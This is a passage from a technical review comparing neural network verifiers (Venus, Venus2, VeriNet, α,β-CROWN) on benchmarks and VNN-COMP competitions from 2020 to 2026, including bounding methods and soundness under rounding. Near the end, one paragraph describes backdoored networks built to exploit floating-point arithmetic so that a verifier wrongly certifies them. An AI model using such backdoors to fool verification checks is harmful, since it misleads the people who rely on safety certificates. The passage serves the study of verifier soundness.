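Venus solved the most queries on MNIST and ACAS Xu, tied with NSVerify on CIFAR-10, and had the lowest total time on all three benchmarks. The paper's strongest result is that no other tool did well on both the image networks and ACAS Xu.

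The speed ratios are less informative. Venus was 21 times faster than Neurify in total on MNIST because Neurify ran out of memory on 35 queries, each of which Botoeva and colleagues counted as a one-hour timeout. Those timeouts make up all but 7 seconds of Neurify's total. On the MNIST queries that Venus, Neurify and NSVerify all solved, Neurify took 7 seconds and Venus took 573. On the queries that the three best tools solved, Neurify was also about twice as fast as Venus for ACAS Xu, though somewhat slower for CIFAR-10. Botoeva and colleagues report that Neurify was faster at finding counterexamples.

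A total of 86,400 seconds means that the tool reached the 24-hour limit. A tool that times out on every query reaches this limit after 24 queries, so Marabou probably never started most of the image queries.

Botoeva and colleagues switched dependency analysis off for ACAS Xu. Venus's result there comes from input splitting and the other techniques, so it is no evidence for the paper's main idea. The evidence for dependencies comes from the image networks, and mainly from an experiment in which Botoeva and colleagues ran Venus on the 100 MNIST queries with different parts enabled:

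| Version | Queries solved | Total time (s) | Time on the 97 queries that every version solved (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M only | 98 | 13,555 | 3,701 |
| With input splitting | 98 | 11,410 | 4,130 |
| With dependency cuts | 98 | 9,729 | 2,503 |
| With ideal cuts | 100 | 6,778 | 3,460 |
| Everything | 100 | 5,953 | 2,573 |

The total times reflect both faster solving and fewer timeouts, each of which adds 3,600 seconds. Dependency cuts made the 97 easier queries about a third faster, but two others still timed out. Ideal cuts saved only about 7% of the time on the easier queries, but with them Venus solved all 100. The three hardest queries took 3,318 seconds with ideal cuts alone and 3,381 with the full version, so adding dependency cuts didn't help on those queries. They account for more than half of the full version's running time. All these results come from one network at one radius.

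NSVerify took 26,907 seconds on the same queries, about twice as long as Venus with only the big-M encoding, so some of Venus's advantage over NSVerify does not come from either kind of cut. Tighter bounds from SIP may explain part of that remaining advantage, but the experiment did not test SIP separately.

Across radii from 0.01 to 0.2, Venus was slowest between 0.05 and 0.07, where the bounds are already loose but counterexamples are still too rare to find easily.

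### Choosing splits by dependency

A dependency cut removes combinations from the search but leaves every binary variable in the program, and the gain depends on how well Gurobi uses the cut. *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2021) uses the same dependencies to remove variables. Its tool, Venus2, splits nodes before it builds the programs.

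Venus2 builds a graph in which each point is a pair of a node and a state, such as "b inactive". An arrow leads from one pair to another if the first forces the second. Venus2 counts the pairs reachable from each node's two states and splits the node with the highest count. In each branch, it fixes that node and every node that depends on it. In the small network, a branch with b inactive also fixes c, which reduces the program's binary variables from three to one. Venus2 discards any branch that would force a node to be both active and inactive, since this is impossible. After a set number of levels, it passes the remaining sub-problems to Gurobi, which can solve them in parallel.

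Building the graph isn't worthwhile for easy problems, so Venus2 first gives Gurobi the original problem and starts splitting only if Gurobi's own search grows past a threshold.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested Venus2 on all the fully connected ReLU benchmarks from the first VNN-COMP, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The MNIST networks had two, four and six layers of 256 nodes each. The numbers of problems solved include:

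| Benchmark | Venus2 | Venus | nnenum | VeriNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (186 problems) | 186 | 184 | 186 | not run |
| MNIST, ε = 0.02 (75 problems) | 75 | 58 | 70 | 61 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.05 (75 problems) | 75 | 31 | 37 | 45 |

The paper's abstract reports "145% performance gains" over the state of the art. This figure comes from average times over all 336 problems, which were 96.6 seconds for Venus2 and 237.0 for nnenum, the second-best tool. The averages include unsolved problems, most of which ran for the full 30 minutes, so a different time limit would have given a different percentage. On ACAS Xu, nnenum was faster, at 1.8 seconds per problem compared with 11.3, and it also solved more of the MNIST problems within 100 seconds. Venus2's advantage is on hard problems, and it is substantial, since Venus2 solved 43 more problems than nnenum.

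It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from dependencies. When Venus2 split randomly chosen nodes, it still solved 18 of the 25 hardest problems (six layers, ε = 0.05), compared with all 25 when it chose nodes by dependency. The original Venus solved three. The choice of node matters, but other changes in Venus2 account for most of the improvement over Venus. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also set the splitting depth and the threshold separately for each benchmark, and both settings affected the results.

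The version the team entered in that year's competition combined the new branching with the older callback cuts. According to the team's description in Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, this version also adjusted the linear relaxation of each node to reduce the error in later layers.

### Aircraft systems

The Imperial group and Boeing used Venus to analyse several networks that Boeing developed. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) covers two of them. One predicts whether an aircraft that is about to land will collide with another vehicle. It has 8 inputs and 256 hidden nodes, and Venus answered every query in under a second. The network was least robust to changes in the other vehicle's speed.

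The second was an image classifier with about 100,000 nodes and 195,075 input values, meant to recognise people and vehicles and to flag anything unfamiliar. Limits on memory and time at first prevented Venus from building the program for it, so Kouvaros and colleagues had to change the encoding to use the fact that each node in a convolutional layer depends on only a few others. They then tested 20 images with a limit of two hours each. At a radius of 0.0001, Venus proved all 20 robust. At 0.001 it proved six, found two counterexamples and timed out on 12, and at 0.01 it proved none and found ten counterexamples.

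A later study, *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023), analysed a network that finds 16 points on a runway in a camera image. Other software uses these points to work out the aircraft's position and orientation during landing. The network has about 1.6 million non-linear elements. By this time Venus had become more like VeriNet. It split nodes and computed bounds with SIP, and it used Gurobi only for sub-problems still undecided when the search reached a size limit.

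Venus could handle brightness changes because a single number describes them. For changes of up to 0.05, it proved that the network found the same points in 16 of 20 images, and it found counterexamples for the other four. Independent changes to every pixel were much harder. At a radius of 0.001, Venus proved none of the 20 images robust. It found counterexamples for eight and timed out on the other 12, with a limit of three hours per query. At 10^-8, the next smaller radius that Kouvaros and colleagues tried, it proved all 20 robust. Adding such a small change to a value near 1 has no effect in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so these proofs have little practical meaning. The counterexamples are more useful, since many look identical to the original image and reveal a real weakness in the network.

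### Cheaper bounds for large networks

To handle the runway network, the team ran fast, loose methods first and used the slower, more precise one only for nodes that were still unstable. In 2025, Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues extended this idea in *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*. Their method starts from reversed SIP, the backward substitution that DEEPSPLIT also uses, but pauses partway to insert the quickly computed bounds it already has for the layer it has reached. If these show that a node is stable, the method drops that node from the remaining steps. This loses no precision, because a stable node needs no relaxation. Each check takes time, so the method uses a separate estimate to decide when one is likely to be worthwhile.

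The time saved depends on the network and the radius. On ResNet18, a standard image model with 11.7 million parameters, the method reduced the time for 50 brightness queries at a radius of 10^-5 from 11,643 to 7,152 seconds. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network with bias-field changes of up to 0.01, it took 18% longer than the ordinary method, because it found too few stable nodes to make up for the time spent on the checks.

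Kouvaros and colleagues also built the method into Venus. The complete verifier's total time on ResNet18 at the smallest radius fell by about a quarter, from 9,243 to 6,915 seconds, excluding five queries that ran out of memory. At a radius of 0.01, all 50 queries timed out with or without the method, which computes the same bounds faster but does not tighten them.

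## How did the tools perform in competitions and independent comparisons?

Nearly all the results so far come from experiments that the tools' own authors designed. The main outside test is VNN-COMP, in which teams enter a tool and may also propose benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of related verification problems, called instances, each with a time limit.

### The 2020 and 2021 competitions

VeriNet and Venus both took part in VNN-COMP 2020, along with six other tools. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes that year as a "friendly competition" with no winner. Each team ran its own tool on its own hardware, which ranged from 4 to 40 CPUs and from 16 to 756 GB of memory, so the running times are not comparable.

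In 2021 the organisers ran every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines of about equal cost. Each team chose between a machine with 48 virtual CPUs and one with a GPU but only eight virtual CPUs. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* sets out the scoring for each instance:

- 10 points for a correct proof, or for a counterexample that simple attacks had missed
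- 1 point for a counterexample that simple attacks had also found
- minus 100 points for a wrong answer
- a bonus of 2 points for the fastest tool and 1 point for the second fastest

On each benchmark, the tool with the most points received 100% and the others received a proportion of that. The total score was the sum of these percentages over the eight scored benchmarks, so the maximum was 800.

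Twelve teams entered. α,β-CROWN, from a group of American universities, came first with 779.7. VeriNet came second with 705.0, and Venus came seventh with 189.2. The table gives the number of instances each tool solved, with its benchmark score in brackets:

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 185 (90.7%) | 185 (97.0%) | 184 (93.1%) |
| MNIST, fully connected | 70 (100%) | 60 (92.7%) | 47 (67.6%) |
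| Database indexing | 75 (100%) | 71 (81.9%) | 35 (28.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, residual networks | 58 (100%) | 48 (88.0%) | not entered |
| MNIST, ReLU and sigmoid | 61 (100%) | 49 (87.8%) | not entered |
| CIFAR-10, Marabou team's networks | 53 (100%) | 52 (86.9%) | not entered |
| CIFAR-10, OVAL team's networks | 14 (89.0%) | 13 (88.4%) | not entered |
| MNIST, pooling layers | 60 (100%) | 58 (82.4%) | not entered |

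VeriNet won no benchmark but did well on all of them. It was the only one of the top four tools that ran without a GPU. It lost some points only on speed. On the networks with pooling layers, it solved 58 instances to α,β-CROWN's 60 but earned no speed bonuses. If the scoring had not included speed bonuses, VeriNet would have scored about 97% there instead of 82%.

Venus ranked low mostly because it entered only three benchmarks. Full marks on all three would have given it 300 points, less than the 339.0 that Marabou scored in fifth place. If only those three benchmarks had counted, Venus would have come fifth. On ACAS Xu, it scored higher than the overall winner.

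On the competition's MNIST networks, with radii of 0.03 and 0.05, Venus solved 47 of 90 instances and VeriNet solved 60. In the Imperial group's own tests on the same networks, by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, Venus2 had solved many more problems than VeriNet. One likely reason for the reversal is the time limit, since the competition allowed two or five minutes per problem instead of 30, and Venus2's advantage had been on hard problems. VeriNet had also improved, since the competition version included DEEPSPLIT.

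### The 2022 competition and after

In 2022 VeriNet came third of eleven tools, with 892.4 points out of 1,300. α,β-CROWN won again with 1,274.9, and MN-BaB, from ETH Zurich, came second with 1,017.5. Venus did not enter. The rules were similar, except that tools now had to supply their counterexamples, and every correct one earned 10 points. VeriNet ran on a GPU this time.

The results that Müller and colleagues report show where VeriNet kept up with the winner and where it fell behind:

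| Benchmark | Inputs that can vary | VeriNet solved | α,β-CROWN solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning controllers | 4–8 | 296 | 296 |
| CIFAR-10 bias fields | 16 | 70 | 70 |
| Probability density networks | 3–14 | 36 | 36 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| Aircraft component lifetime | 2–200 | 59 | 60 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 784 | 71 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10, OVAL team's networks | about 3,100 | 18 | 26 |
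| CIFAR-10, residual networks | about 3,100 | 55 | 71 |
| Large residual networks | 3,100–12,000 | 51 | 69 |
| VGGNet16 | 1–95,000 | 6 | 15 |
| Image segmentation | about 4,300 | 3 | 39 |
| Database systems | 1–4 | 57 | 152 |

VeriNet matched α,β-CROWN on four benchmarks, all with at most 16 inputs. Its best score was 99.9%, on the reinforcement learning controllers. It fell behind on the image classifiers and did worst on image segmentation, where it scored 6.4%. It solved three segmentation instances in 257 to 272 seconds each, close to the 300-second limit. α,β-CROWN solved one of them in 2.3 seconds. VeriNet also fell behind on the database benchmark, which has few inputs but includes some networks with a complicated internal structure.

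VeriNet and α,β-CROWN differed almost entirely in how many instances they proved safe. VeriNet proved 526, compared with 723 for α,β-CROWN, but found 228 counterexamples, one more than α,β-CROWN. This fits the developers' own experiments, in which the gradient search for counterexamples was one of VeriNet's strongest parts.

That was VeriNet's last entry, and Venus's was in 2021. Neither is among the tools listed or ranked in the competition reports for 2023 to 2026. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), lists seven entrants, and *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), lists eight. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranks seven. *The 7th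 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 13. In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first, Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, second, and the French tool PyRAT third.

Outsiders can't fully reproduce VeriNet's 2022 result. The team linked to an older version of the code, and Müller and colleagues note that the competition version "is not public". VeriNet also needs a licence for Xpress, a commercial solver, when run on large networks. The Venus team published the exact version it entered in 2021, which needs a Gurobi licence. Kouvaros and colleagues were still adding faster bounds to Venus in 2025, after it had left the competition.

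### How α,β-CROWN computes its bounds

α,β-CROWN has won every ranked competition. Like VeriNet, it propagates linear bounds through the network and splits nodes when the bounds are too loose. The main differences are in how it chooses the lines around each node and how it uses the splits:

1. VeriNet sets the slopes of its lines by a fixed formula. α,β-CROWN gives the lower line of each unstable node an adjustable slope, α, between 0 and 1. Every such slope gives a valid bound, because ReLU(z) is never less than α·z.
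2. It calculates how the final bound would change if each α changed slightly, and moves the slopes in the direction that tightens the bound. It repeats this step many times (gradient ascent).
3. After a split, it adds the new constraint to the bound itself, multiplied by an adjustable weight, β, and optimises β in the same way. VeriNet passes such constraints to an LP solver, and Venus leaves them to a MILP solver.

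The small network from earlier (x1 in [0, 1], x2 in [−1, 1], a = x1 + x2, b = −x1 + x2, c = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)) shows what this gains. To bound c from below, take the lower line α·a for the first node and the upper line (b + 2)/3 for the second. This gives

c ≥ α(x1 + x2) − (−x1 + x2 + 2)/3 = (α + 1/3)·x1 + (α − 1/3)·x2 − 2/3.

The smallest value of the right-hand side over the allowed inputs is −2/3 − |α − 1/3|. Setting the slope α to 1 gives −4/3, the bound from DEEPSPLIT's reversed SIP. A slope of 2/3 gives −1, as in VeriNet's error-based SIP. Gradient ascent moves α towards 1/3, where the bound is −2/3. Venus's relaxed program gives the same −2/3, but needs a solver to find it.

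Now suppose that the verifier has split node a and is working on the branch where a is inactive. In this branch c = −ReLU(b), and the upper line for b gives a lower bound of −1. But a is at most zero here, so adding β·a, with β at least zero, can only lower the right-hand side, and the bound stays valid:

c ≥ −(−x1 + x2 + 2)/3 + β(x1 + x2).

At β = 1/3 the x2 terms cancel, and the bound rises from −1 to −2/3. Computing the bound requires no solver, and the bound is still valid if the optimisation stops early.

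These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which a GPU does quickly. However, α,β-CROWN still uses MILP. In 2021 it used Gurobi to tighten the bounds of individual nodes on several benchmarks, including the MNIST one where it solved 23 more instances than Venus.

### What explains the ranking

The competition results are consistent with this method being better, but they don't isolate its effect. Brix and colleagues conclude that successful tools use GPUs to handle tight LP and MILP encodings efficiently. The top three tools in 2022 all combined a GPU with linear bounds and branch and bound. VeriNet was one of them, so this combination can't explain why it finished behind the other two.

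A tool doesn't need a GPU to rank highly. VeriNet came second without one in 2021, and Marabou and PyRAT took second and third place on CPU machines in 2023, then swapped places in 2024. But a GPU seems to have made VeriNet faster. In both 2021 and 2022, the organisers ran a set of CIFAR-10 networks whose scores didn't count towards the ranking. VeriNet was the fastest tool on 5 instances in 2021 and on 109 in 2022, when it also had the highest score on that set. Part of that increase is because two of its fastest rivals had left the competition.

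Brix and colleagues acknowledge that adding up percentages favours tools that support every benchmark. This hardly affects the comparison between VeriNet and α,β-CROWN, which both entered every benchmark, but it largely determined Venus's position. Venus supported only ReLU networks, so it could not handle the sigmoid networks in 2021.

Teams could also tune their tools for each benchmark, so the scores partly measure how much work a team put in. VeriNet lost points in 2021 because of the speed bonuses, which ended in 2023.

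### Comparisons outside the competition

Researchers outside the Imperial group tested how much Venus's performance depends on its MILP solver's settings, which Venus's developers had left at their defaults. No single new configuration helped much on average. A configuration could be 500 times faster than the default on one problem but time out on another that the default solved. They therefore used an automated search to find several configurations that complemented each other, and ran them in parallel.

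This tuning reduced Venus's average CPU time by a factor of 10.3 on an MNIST network trained for robustness, 7.3 on the MNIST network from the Venus paper, and 3.0 on ACAS Xu. The average for the first network excludes problems that none of the untuned versions could solve. Timeouts fell by a factor of 1.6 on the first network and 2.8 on the second. These gains are as large as many of the differences between competing verifiers, so a comparison that runs Venus with default settings may reflect Gurobi's defaults as much as Venus's method.

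In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) compared verifiers on local robustness and found no single best one among either the CPU or the GPU tools. The best choice depended on the network, the dataset and the perturbation radius, which is a reason not to read too much into any single ranking. König and colleagues see "major potential" in running several verifiers in parallel or choosing one for each problem.

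The α,β-CROWN team, a competitor, has also compared its methods with Venus2. Zhou and colleagues gave their cuts to a MILP solver so that their usual GPU solver could not account for the result. They report a speedup over Venus2, even though Venus2 also splits the problem before calling its solver and their version did not. A separate branch-and-bound run had already produced the cuts, so the MILP solver did not have to find them itself.

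*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), from the same team, shows that MILP still has a role. The team combined α-CROWN's bounds with an ordinary MILP solver and tested the combination on OVAL's CIFAR-10 networks, which have about 3,000 to 7,000 ReLU nodes. It solved four more instances than any tool in the 2021 competition. The solver explored far fewer branches than specialised verifiers because the cuts it generated before branching were often almost enough to prove the property. The team then built a verifier that runs the MILP solver alongside the GPU search and adds its cuts as they appear, so a slow solver never holds up the search.

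### Wrong answers and rounding errors

The organisers recorded no wrong answers from VeriNet in 2021 or 2022. Debona, which builds on VeriNet's 2020 code, had 14 in 2021, and Marabou had 26.

The organisers counted one of Venus's answers as incorrect. This was probably on the database benchmark, where Venus solved 35 instances but received 250 points instead of 350. The penalty did not change its rank. Tools did not yet have to supply counterexamples, so the organisers counted an answer as incorrect if one tool disagreed with all the others. They acknowledged that the tool that disagreed could be right, so Venus's answer may have been correct.

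A clean record in the competition is only weak evidence of soundness, because if a verifier wrongly reports a network safe, the organisers can detect the error only when another tool finds a counterexample. Rounding errors are particularly hard to catch this way, because they matter most when a network is very close to breaking its specification. VeriNet does not protect against them, which is normal in the field. Brix and colleagues write that "few or none" of the tools entered up to 2022 were sound under floating-point arithmetic. In 2021 only ERAN offered such a guarantee, and it did not cover ERAN's LP solver. Protecting against rounding errors made ERAN's arithmetic up to 64 times slower than ordinary 32-bit calculation.

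Someone who deliberately exploits rounding can make a verifier give wrong results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes tests on networks with hidden backdoors, whose behaviour depends on how a particular machine carries out its arithmetic. MN-BaB, the runner-up in 2022, wrongly certified a robust accuracy (the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every allowed change) of 97% for all but one of the backdoors. It reported 0% for the other, but only because its own arithmetic had triggered the backdoor.

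Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that missed the specification by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem: one tool could prove the original property while another "disproved" the relaxed version, and both could count as correct. For 2026 the organisers therefore changed the check:

- The input must lie exactly within the allowed set. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software.
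- If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrules any tool that reported the network safe.
- If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 10^-4, the tool still gets full points, but its answer can't be used to penalise others.

The new check makes borderline results reproducible, but it doesn't prove what the network would output in exact arithmetic, because the reference software also rounds numbers.
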